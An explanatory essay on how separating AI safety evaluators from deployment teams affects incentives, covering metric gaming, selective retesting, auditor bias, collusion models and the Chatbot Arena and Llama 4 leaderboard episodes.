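# Separating AI safety evaluators from deployment teams: effects on incentives and metric gaming

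## What does it mean to separate evaluators from deployment teams?

AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. AI companies run these tests before they release a system and often again afterwards, and the results influence whether the system is released, to whom, and with what restrictions. Evaluators are the people or teams who run these tests. The deployment team is everyone whose work or reward depends on releasing the system or using it inside the company, such as product managers, engineers with a launch date and executives with revenue targets. Sometimes these are the same people. Separation is any arrangement that makes evaluators less dependent on the deployment team. People disagree about whether it makes safety measurements more accurate or only shifts the distortion elsewhere, such as to the choice of tests or the release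 decision.

### What an evaluation produces

Evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a 2026 report by the American public broadcaster NPR. Some tests measure capability in areas such as hacking or biology, some check for bad behaviour such as lying, and others examine the company's own safety procedures. After a worrying result, the company may disclose the problem, postpone the release or make the system refuse certain tasks. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the decision to release, so one launch can involve several rounds of the same test.

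*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, breaks a directed test into steps. Evaluators pick a target, such as a particular risk of harm, turn it into something they can observe and count, measure it, and judge the result against a standard such as "safe enough". The paper also covers open-ended probing, which has no fixed metric and often helps evaluators find out what to test. Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluation is never neutral, because somebody has to choose what to evaluate, how to measure it and which results count as good.

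In a hypothetical case, a company's release threshold requires a model to comply with fewer than 5% of 500 harmful test requests, which means 24 at most. The model's true compliance rate, across all the requests that the 500 are supposed to represent, is 6%. It will therefore comply with 30 of the 500 on average, so it ought to fail.

The evaluators' measurement might be 30 out of 500. Their interpretation covers whether the 500 requests resemble what a determined criminal would type, and whether one percentage point over the limit is a real excess or noise. They may then recommend that the company hold the model back until its safeguards improve. The person who makes the final decision is usually not an evaluator. A company can protect any one of these four steps without protecting the others.

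### Seven respects in which evaluators can be separate

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The word "independent" is broad here, because evaluators can depend on a deployment team, or on the company behind it, in at least seven ways.

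- Reporting line: who manages the evaluators, and whether that manager also answers for the launch.
- Pay: who funds them, and whether a bonus, a shareholding or the next contract depends on release. Under a client-pays model, the organisation under assessment chooses and pays its own assessor.
- Staffing: who hires, promotes and dismisses them, where they worked before and where they hope to work next.
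- Access: which versions of the system they can test, with what internal records, how much computing power and how many days, and who can cut any of this off.
- Test secrecy: whether the people and processes that train the system can see the test items. A held-out test is one whose items the evaluators keep from them.
- Publication: who decides what outsiders get to read, and whether the company can edit or delay it.
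- Authority: what a bad result sets in motion, which may be a memo, a mandatory delay or a veto.

Real evaluators are usually separate in some of these ways and dependent in others. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit in the field, said in one of its reports that it has autonomy over its research methods and takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. It acknowledged that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. METR is therefore largely separate in pay but depends on the companies for access. Its staffing is also only partly separate. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff.

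SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, published the conditions under which it assessed OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to five business days. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio got four and narrowed the scope of its work. It was free to publish that fact but could not get more time. The consulting firm Accenture is to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and also has a separate business relationship with another part of Anthropic.

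Some of this dependence is hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with ties to an AI company would make evaluation staff more independent but somewhat less competent.

Strong separation in one respect also cannot make up for weak separation in another. Suppose that the evaluators in the 5% example are paid from a public fund and report to nobody at the company, but the training team has seen the 500 requests and trained the model to refuse them. The evaluators will honestly count perhaps ten compliances and report 2%. That figure will be accurate for the test, but the model will still comply with about 6% of the harmful requests it receives elsewhere.

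### The range of arrangements

In the least separated arrangement, the deployment team tests its own system. Its members know the system best and can fix a fault the day they find it, but they have no separation from the launch. A company can instead set up an internal evaluation team with its own manager. The two teams then have separate reporting lines up to the first manager they share, who may be the chief executive. The company still pays the evaluators, and they often hold its shares. For more separation, the company can have internal auditors check the evaluators' work and report to the board of directors instead of to management.

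Corporate risk managers have a standard scheme for these internal layers, the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, issued the latest version in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. The first line is the managers and staff who run operations and own the risks from day to day. The second line is the risk specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent opinion on how well the whole arrangement works. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), internal audit takes on no management responsibility or decision-making authority. In an AI company, the deployment team would sit in the first line and an internal evaluation team would most naturally sit in the second, which is still part of management. *Three lines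 of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) collects criticisms of the model from writers on finance and audit. Second-line staff can be too close to the profit-seeking staff, may lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, so its standing rests on wide adoption and plausibility.

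The simplest external arrangement is for the company to hire an outside firm. The firm has its own management and a reputation to protect, but under the client-pays model it also has a contract to renew. Schuett gives three further drawbacks of external audit compared with internal audit: outsiders may lack context, the company may not want to share sensitive information with them, and an audit typically covers only one moment. An embedded evaluator, who belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the company with access to its internal systems, addresses all three problems. However, working so closely with the company's staff may make the evaluator less independent of them. Critics raise a similar concern about internal auditors, who in some industries have a reputation for teaming up with the management they are supposed to watch.

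Public bodies are the evaluators most separate from the deployment team. They have public funding, no clients to lose and, in some cases, legal powers. But a public body with no legal right to examine a system needs the company's permission to do so, just as a private firm does. The order from self-testing to public body is therefore a fair guide to how separate evaluators are in pay and reporting line, but a poor guide to their access. An internal team that can log in to the system may have better access than a government agency that must arrange an appointment.

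### Metric gaming, honest error and fraud

This matters because people act differently when something they care about depends on a number. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, learned this at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he estimated how much money the public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years it had broken down. Similar relations were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the relation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper he first gave in 1975, Goodhart (1984) remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". This is the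 original form of Goodhart's law. The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's essay on the auditing of British universities.

Campbell's law, which dates from the same period, goes further. The American social scientist Donald Campbell wrote that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it will face, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a schools experiment in Texarkana, where the authorities paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the children the answers to particular test items. This made the scores meaningless, as Goodhart's law predicts,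 and also made the teaching worse, which is the further harm Campbell described.

Metric gaming means improving a measured score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this "hitting the target and missing the point". They describe how, during the 2005 election campaign, a voter complained to Tony Blair that patients in many places could not book a family doctor's appointment more than 48 hours ahead, because doctors had a target to see patients within that time.

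Gaming differs from honest error because it pushes results towards release, while honest error has no preferred direction. If the evaluators in the 5% example draw their 500 requests fairly, the count will scatter around 30 with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 5.3. The model will pass by luck, with a count of 24 or fewer, about 15% of the time. Chance will make it look worse than it is about as often. To game the test, the deployment team might swap the requests that the model handles badly for easier ones, or train the model on the 500 until it refuses them all. Fraud differs from both because it misreports the count, as when somebody counts 30 compliances and writes down 22.

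The line between gaming and fraud is blurry. Bevan and Hood put fabrication in the same class as exploiting ambiguous definitions, and a team that decides, after seeing the results, that a half-answered request does not count as compliance is somewhere near that line. Bevan and Hood distinguish "honest triers", who share the goals behind the target and do not manipulate the figures, from "reactive gamers", who share the goals but will game the target when they have reason and opportunity. They warn that honest triers may turn into gamers if they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Others do not share the goals at all and manipulate data to hide what they do. Gaming can also be unintentional, since an engineer who tunes a model to the known test requests raises its score without making it safer, whether they do it in good faith or on purpose.

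Bevan and Hood list four situations that are possible when an organisation reports that it has met a target, and they also apply when a company reports that its model has a 4% failure rate on a safety test. The model may be that safe. It may be that safe on the risks the test covers but worse on those it leaves out. It may have learned to refuse requests worded like the test's while still helping anyone who words them differently. Or the number may be false. A board member who reads only that the model passed cannot tell which of these is true, and the practical case for a separate evaluator is largely that someone should be able to.

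### Two rival answers

Supporters of separation argue that evaluators who gain nothing from a release, and do not report to people who do, have less reason to pick easy requests or explain away a bad result. A model that truly fails on 6% of requests is then more likely to be recorded as failing on about 6%.

The opposing view is that separation does not reduce the deployment team's wish to release. A team that can no longer change the count can still press for a gentler set of requests, give the evaluators four days instead of 20, or persuade an executive that the threshold should have been 7%. This is called displacement, in which a distortion moves to another step of the assessment after someone protects the first. Bevan and Hood's account of the English health service partly supports both sides. They describe independent third parties as one possible way to limit cheating under a target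 system, but add that the credibility of such bodies was precarious in England because most had only limited independence.

There appears to be no controlled study of separation inside an AI company. The debate therefore relies on economic theory, measured results from other fields, and what AI companies and their evaluators have disclosed about their own practice. Both answers can be true of the same company, and then the important questions are how much distortion returns and whether anyone can see it. Anyone who can read the rule can see that a threshold has moved from 5% to 7%, but an easier set of 500 requests may be obvious only to the people who chose it.

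## Why would a team that wants to release a system measure its safety badly?

A team that both ships a system and tests it can make the system look safer than it is without misreporting any numbers. It can put too little effort into testing, repeat a test until the system passes, or interpret unclear answers in its own favour. The argument about effort comes from economic theory, the one about repeated tests from simple probability, and the one about unclear answers from experiments on people outside AI. There is less direct evidence from AI companies, and the best of it concerns capability rankings.

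### Divided effort

An AI company may reward a team for shipping on time and also expect it to test the system carefully. The company can easily check the release date, but it is much harder to check whether the team spent its last week searching for dangerous behaviour or just ran the usual questions once. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how people divide their effort when some tasks are easier to measure than others. Their opening example was a dispute about paying schoolteachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and good writing, which the test did not cover.

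Applied to an AI company, the model has an employee who puts effort t₁ into release and effort t₂ into careful testing. This costs the employee C(t₁, t₂) in time and strain, and brings the company a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The company cannot see effort directly. It sees a rough sign of the release effort, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ², and it has no measure of the testing effort at all. It pays a wage that rises in a straight line with what it sees:

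w = αx + β

Here β is the fixed salary and α is the strength of the incentive, such as the size of a launch bonus. A bonus that depends partly on luck is worth less to an employee who dislikes risk. In the model, this reduces its value by ½rα²σ², where r is the employee's aversion to risk. The company chooses α to maximize B − C − ½rα²σ², knowing that the employee will divide their effort to suit themselves.

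The answer depends on whether the two efforts are substitutes in the employee's cost, which means that an extra hour on release makes an extra hour on testing more burdensome. In symbols this is C₁₂ > 0, where the subscripts mark derivatives with respect to t₁ and t₂. The best incentive is then

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the company's gains from a little more effort on release and on testing. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of testing effort the company loses for each unit of release effort it gains. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra release effort minus the value of the testing it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the employee dislikes risk or the measure is noisy.

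Suppose an hour of release effort is worth $100 to the company and displaces 0.8 hours of testing, and ignore risk. If an hour of testing is worth $50, the best bonus falls from $100 to $60 per hour of release effort. If it is worth $125, the best bonus is zero. Above $125, the best bonus is negative, so the company would do better to penalise speed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be the best linear contract, even for a worker who does not mind risk. Their example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, and without any care the job is worthless. The builder minds only the total amount of work, not how it is divided between the two, so any bonus for punctuality draws all of the builder's effort away from care. Under a fixed wage, the builder will still do a reasonable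 amount of work and will divide it as the owner asks. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems fair for most safety researchers.

Neglect is especially convenient in safety testing because it makes the results look better. Evaluators find dangerous behaviour by looking for it, and a team that tries three ways of phrasing a harmful request will usually find less than a team that tries 300. A deployment team that neglects this search therefore reports fewer faults, whereas a teacher who neglects writing gets pupils who write badly, which somebody may notice.

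The model is weakest when release work and testing help each other. A team that finds a fault early may ship sooner, and engineers who know the system well may test it faster. In that case C₁₂ could be negative, and a launch bonus would also encourage testing. This seems plausible in the early months of a project. In the last week before a launch, though, both tasks usually have to share the same people and computing budget, and each extra day of testing delays the launch by a day.

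*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three reasons for companies to test well: a good reputation with customers and recruits, compliance with regulation, and safety work that also makes a product more useful. But these benefits go to the whole company, often years later, while a launch bonus goes to one team that quarter, so a chief executive can want careful testing and still pay people in a way that discourages it.

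Besides weaker bonuses, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose designing jobs differently. In a version of their model with two identical workers, the employer should never make both responsible for the same task. If one is to work less than the other, that worker should get all the hardest-to-measure tasks and weaker incentives, while the other gets the easy-to-measure tasks and stronger incentives. For an AI company, this would mean giving safety testing to people who have no launch bonus. This is a theoretical argument for separating testers' pay from launches, and doing so would not make the quality of their testing easier to measure.

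### Repeated tests and selective reporting

A team that tests diligently can still get a misleading result if it tests often enough. The hypothetical model from the previous section has a true compliance rate of 6% and passes if it complies at most 24 times out of 500. It passes one fair test by luck about 15% of the time. The chance that it fails all ten of ten tests is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the chance of at least one pass is about 80%. The chance of at least one pass is 56% with five tests and 96% with 20. The best of ten results will show about 22 compliances on average, or 4.4%.

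This calculation assumes that the model's true rate stays at 6% throughout, that every test uses a fresh random draw of 500 requests, and that the team reports a pass and leaves out the failures. The last assumption matters most. The team counts compliances accurately in either case, but if it pooled all ten tests, it would have 5,000 requests and about 300 compliances, against a limit of 249. The model would pass only about 0.1% of the time.

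A team can do this without intending to mislead. After a failure, the engineers look for something to fix, such as a badly worded request or a fault in the scoring software, and test again, but they rarely look after a pass. Even if none of their fixes makes any difference, the model will pass on about the seventh attempt on average, and the team will probably believe that the last fix worked. Some bank loan officers have similarly re-entered applicants' details until the credit score was high enough. Retesting is right when a fix works, but a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether it did.

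The tests are often not independent. A company is more likely to try ten variants of a model on the same 500 requests than one model on ten fresh sets, and closely related variants tend to fail on the same requests. If the ten scores have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one pass falls from 80% to about 52%, using a normal approximation. If they are perfectly correlated, it falls to 15%, the same as for a single test, because all ten variants pass or fail together.

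Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied this problem for public rankings of language models. In their illustrative scenarios, picking the best of 27 related variants requires the same extra statistical caution as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. They also trained families of variants to measure how similar the scores were. In one family, the correlation was 0.90 across all test questions pooled, but only 0.46 for the average of two benchmarks, the kind of score the leaderboard uses for ranking. The smaller benchmark had 9% of the questions but caused about 91% of the random variation in the average. So variants that look almost identical on most questions can still give a developer several real chances at a lucky score. But this result depends on how one models the randomness. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects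 of the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

### Motivated judgement

Evaluators can disagree about what counts as compliance, because a model may refuse a request and then supply half of the dangerous steps anyway. Suppose that eight of the 30 compliances in the example are borderline. An evaluator who counts six of them as refusals gets 24, which is a pass, and may sincerely believe that each judgment is right.

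In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that conflicts of interest usually distort professional work without the professional noticing. They wrote after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. American companies choose and pay their auditors, and often hire them later. At that time, companies also bought large amounts of consulting from the same accounting firms, and by 1999 such extra services made up 66% of the major firms' revenue. Economists had mostly modelled auditors as deciding whether to collude with clients, but Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception. They use the term "moral seduction" for the way these pressures gradually slant most auditors' conclusions without their noticing.

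Their claim rests on earlier psychological experiments, some of which team members had helped run. Messick and Sentis found that people who divide scarce resources honestly believe they deserve more than neutral observers think they do. Babcock and colleagues gave people on opposite sides of a dispute the same information, and each side still read it in its own favour. Thompson found that even a superficial tie to an interested party changes how people interpret ambiguous facts. Diekmann and colleagues found that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors ordinarily approve or reject accounts that the client has drawn up, and an evaluator who signs off a summary drafted by the deployment team is in much the same position.

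*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) later tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements by comparing what participants stated publicly with what they judged privately. Affiliation with an interested party swayed both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The paper concludes that participants believed their biased assessments. If so, neither rewarding accuracy nor appealing to honesty will reliably remove the bias.

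Small concessions may also build up. Moore and colleagues suggest that an auditor might allow a doubtful accounting practice one year, accept something slightly worse the next year to justify the first decision, and end up helping to hide the whole series. They offer this as a hypothesis about Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and did not show that it happened there. Something similar could happen with successive versions of an AI model, when the team has already excused a certain kind of half-answer in the last release.

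Evaluators are also influenced by who will read their results. People who must justify themselves to an audience with known views tend to shift towards those views and find reasons for them. They reason more self-critically when they respect the audience but don't know its views. An evaluator who reports to the head of the launch knows that their boss wants to hear that the system is safe to release.

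The evidence from real audits is weaker than the evidence from experiments. Some studies found that high consulting fees biased auditors' judgement, and others disputed this finding. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that there was only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors made audits worse. Nelson, an accounting scholar, replied that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data before acting. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk.

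Unconscious bias leaves no written evidence of intent. When American regulators held hearings in 2000, the accounting industry pointed out that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues respond that a search for proof of intent will fail if there was no intent. This is reasonable, but it also makes their theory very hard to test on any one audit. Affiliation biases ambiguous judgements in experiments, and professionals show the same weakness in several studies, but nobody has measured how large the effect is when engineers grade their own company's AI model.

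### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI involves Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public leaderboard. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into a score for each model. High scores bring publicity, and companies advertise them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories,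 and suspect that only some providers knew private testing was possible. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models competed on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest.

Researchers disagree about how much a company gains from private testing. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how the best score grows with the number of variants. Their paper is inconsistent about the gain, giving it as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response, objects that the simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. Its own simulation of identical submissions found negligible differences after 50 variants, an effect at least ten times smaller than the one Singh and colleagues reported.

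In a small experiment on the live leaderboard, Singh and colleagues also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If these are ordinary 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average by luck alone. That is well below the paper's simulated gains but enough to climb several places. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

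Some of the gain from choosing among different versions is real, because one version may please voters more. The rest is luck and should fade as new votes come in. In its defence, LMArena stated that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, and its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" with fresh votes. This is a good defence of the score a few months later, but a weaker one of the score on launch day, when companies and journalists quote it most.

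It is also unclear how much most leaderboard positions mean. Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between one model and the next on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of these, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing, even without adjusting for hidden variants. Private selection matters mainly for the few gaps that would otherwise look convincing.

### The Llama 4 case

Meta's use of the leaderboard caused a second problem, because the model that voters judged, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one people could download. Meta's launch announcement had advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". LMArena later wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements on his blog.

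The experimental version ranked second, behind a Google model, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena then added the version that Meta had actually released, which ranked 32nd according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Even so, a reader of the announcement could easily have taken 1417 as the score of the released model.

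LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, changed its rules in response to the two controversies. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected another 2,000 votes. It also promised to state openly that every provider may test several variants. In its September policy, LMArena (2025) limited the leaderboard to generally available models, and it began a public log of changes to its method. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict public limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time. Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the main point, that companies have a strong incentive to game the leaderboard if they can quietly drop their worse scores.

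### From capability rankings to safety tests

Chatbot Arena measures what people like, so none of this shows that a company has ever picked a model by its luckiest safety score. But the same arithmetic applies to any noisy test. A release threshold may even make the problem worse, because a lucky score only has to pass it, rather than beat every competitor. The Llama 4 case is also relevant to safety testing, because a safety result for one version of a model is weak evidence about another version that the company tuned differently before release.

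Chatbot Arena differs in two ways from a deployment team testing the safety of its own system. First, outsiders cast the votes, so the case shows that a company can benefit from selection even when somebody else does the measuring, as long as the company decides which result the public sees. Second, the contests took place on a public website, which allowed Singh and colleagues to count Meta's variants. If a company runs a safety test ten times on its own computers, an outsider has no comparable way to count the attempts.

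The incentive to look good may be growing for safety tests as well. In their 2026 essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that AI measurement, including public safety audits, is subject to the same competitive pressures as the systems it assesses. They argue this in general terms and do not measure the size of the effect. But a company with a poor leaderboard rank loses some publicity, while a failed safety test can delay its product. A deployment team therefore probably has at least as much reason to want a lucky safety result as a lucky ranking.

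## How can separation help, and by what routes can the distortion return?

When a company gives safety testing to people who have no launch bonus, the deployment team still wants to launch and may try to win the new evaluators over. Economists model this kind of problem with an owner, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor whom the owner hires to watch the agent. In an AI company, these are the board or chief executive, the deployment team, and the evaluators. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions within such a hierarchy can greatly affect an organisation's efficiency, and may considerably reduce the supervisor's effort and the communication between levels. Later economists applied the theory to auditing. Nobody appears to have tested these models inside an AI company, so they can show how separation might work but not how large its effect is.

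### When an evaluator will report a flaw

Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, works through a simple version. An owner hires a manager whose ability only the manager knows. An able manager can pretend to be less able, accept an easier profit target and pocket the difference, which economists call an information rent. The owner can also hire an auditor, who finds proof of the manager's ability with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. The auditor cannot forge proof but can hide it, so the manager will offer a payment for silence. Secret payments are awkward to arrange, and each dollar the manager gives is worth only k dollars to the auditor, where k is at most 1. If the rent is U, the auditor tells the truth when the owner's reward for proof, W, is large enough:

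W ≥ kU

An AI evaluator who hides a flaw also risks discovery, and may have a personal stake in the launch. With these two additions, the evaluator reports the flaw when

r + qF > kD + s

Here r is the reward for an accurate report, q is the chance that somebody later discovers the concealment, and F is what the evaluator loses if that happens. On the other side, D is the value of the launch to the deployment team, k is the fraction of D that the team can pass on to the evaluator, and s is what the evaluator personally loses if the report delays the launch. The team is unlikely to offer cash for silence, but it might offer a good reference, a job on the product side or a friendlier working life.

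Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw a week before launch. Reporting it brings $5,000 in bonus and reputation. If the evaluator covers it up, there is a 10% chance that someone would find out, and the evaluator would then lose $200,000 in earnings. The left side of the condition is therefore $5,000 + 10% × $200,000 = $25,000. The launch is worth $100,000 to the deployment team, whose head is also the evaluator's manager and can easily do favours, so k is 0.3 and silence is worth $30,000 to the evaluator. Since this is more than $25,000, the evaluator stays silent.

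The company now moves the evaluators to a different manager. The head of the launch has fewer favours to give, so k falls to 0.1 and silence is worth only $10,000. The evaluator will report the flaw, and separation has worked. But the new reporting line doesn't change s. If the evaluator also holds $500,000 of company shares, hopes to sell them soon after the launch, and expects a delay to reduce their price by 4%, reporting the flaw costs another $20,000, and silence is again worth $30,000, as it was before the reorganisation.

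Shares can also give an evaluator a reason to be honest, because they lose value if a hidden flaw later causes a scandal. This incentive is stronger for someone who must keep the shares for ten years than for someone who can sell them next month.

The condition describes only deliberate silence. A heavier penalty for concealment would do little to reduce the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe, but removing an evaluator's shares or launch bonus should help with both.

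An evaluator can also agree not to look for problems. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish two bargains between supervisor and agent. In one, the supervisor and agent misrepresent what the supervisor found. In the other, the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. They show that the owner can ignore the second bargain when monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. That condition may often fail in AI safety testing, where a thorough search for dangerous behaviour can take weeks of skilled work. The second bargain is also hard to punish. Outsiders who later find a flaw can show that the evaluators missed it, but seldom that they missed it on purpose, so q is close to zero.

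### Independence and information

Suzuki's model also gives a rough way to weigh an evaluator's independence against their knowledge. Without an auditor, the owner loses the whole rent U to an able manager. With one, the owner still loses U when the auditor finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − p. When the auditor does find proof, the owner pays kU to make honesty worthwhile. The expected cost falls from U to [(1 − p) + pk]U, so before the auditor's fee the owner saves

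p(1 − k)U

The saving depends on the product p(1 − k), where p is how much the auditor can find out and 1 − k is how hard the auditor is to bribe. The owner saves nothing if the auditor can be bribed at full value (k = 1), even if the auditor knows everything, or if the auditor never learns anything (p = 0), even if the auditor is incorruptible.

Suppose an in-house evaluation team would find a given flaw 80% of the time but is fairly open to persuasion, with k at 0.5. Its value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of the rent. An outside firm with four days and limited access would find the flaw 40% of the time, with k at 0.1, so its value is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The in-house team is slightly more useful despite being less independent. If the outside firm had the in-house team's access and found the flaw 80% of the time, its value would double to 0.72.

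Suzuki notes that the company auditor in Japanese firms often has a great deal of inside information but doubtful independence from management. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models the use of internal and external auditors together. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are costly and never collude. The best contract may send in external auditors at random, so the owner doesn't have to pay for them every time.

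In the example of the evaluator with shares, the company could have an outside firm repeat the test on one release in four, choosing which one only after its own evaluators have reported. If the firm finds a hidden flaw 60% of the time, this adds a 15% chance of discovery to the original 10%. The combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, which raises the left side of the condition from $25,000 to $52,000. That is more than the $30,000 that silence is worth under the new manager, and more than the $50,000 it would be worth to a shareholding evaluator under the old one. At $200,000 per repeat, the average cost is $50,000 per release.

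Outside checks work only if nobody can predict which release will be checked and the outsiders are independent. Kofman and Lawarree assume that they are. But a firm that depends on the company for its next contract may have an incentive not to report problems honestly.

Kofman and Lawarree also found that punishing the manager more harshly makes collusion more expensive for the owner to prevent, because the manager will pay a larger bribe to avoid the punishment. In the example, suppose that the deployment team's leaders would lose their jobs as well as their bonuses if a test failed, so that D rises to $300,000. Even at k = 0.1, the favours are now worth $30,000, and an evaluator without any shares will stay silent unless the company raises the reward or the risk of discovery.

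Suzuki reaches a related result, that the distortion can be worse with an auditor than without one if the owner cannot resist rewriting the manager's contract after reading the auditor's report. A rough parallel would be a company that tells its deployment team how it will respond to a bad result and then responds more harshly.

The internal auditor's closest existing equivalent is the internal audit team in the three lines model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that such a team could identify ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also points to guidance on coordinating internal and external auditors. He accepts that senior management can capture internal auditors, which would raise k. He also accepts that the benefits depend on whether the auditors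 can recognise an ineffective practice, which would limit p.

### Advocates instead of a neutral investigator

So far the aim has been an evaluator with no stake in the result. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, instead proposed hiring two people with opposite stakes, much as a court hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the reasoning using a decision maker who can move policy in either direction or leave it alone. There may be evidence for either move, and finding it takes effort that nobody can verify. The quality of the evidence is also hard to write into a contract, so the decision maker can base rewards only on the final decision. If a single investigator searches for both kinds of evidence, evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other. An investigator who works hard and finds both therefore leaves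 policy unchanged and earns the same reward as one who finds nothing.

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to tighten a model's restrictions, loosen them or keep them. Each search for evidence costs the investigator $10,000 of effort and succeeds with probability x = 0.4. The company can hire one advocate for tightening and one for loosening, and pay each only if the decision goes their way. That happens when an advocate finds evidence and the opponent does not, which has probability x(1 − x) = 0.24. A reward of $10,000/0.24, or about $41,700, is just enough to make the search worthwhile, and the company pays $20,000 on average for both searches.

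A single investigator who must search both sides needs a much larger reward. After one search, they have a 40% chance of changing the decision. A second search raises this only to 48%, because its findings may cancel those of the first. To make the second search worthwhile, the reward must be $10,000/0.08, or $125,000. The company then pays $60,000 on average for the same information. If x is 0.5 or more, the second search doesn't raise the chance, and no reward based on the decision will persuade one investigator to do both.

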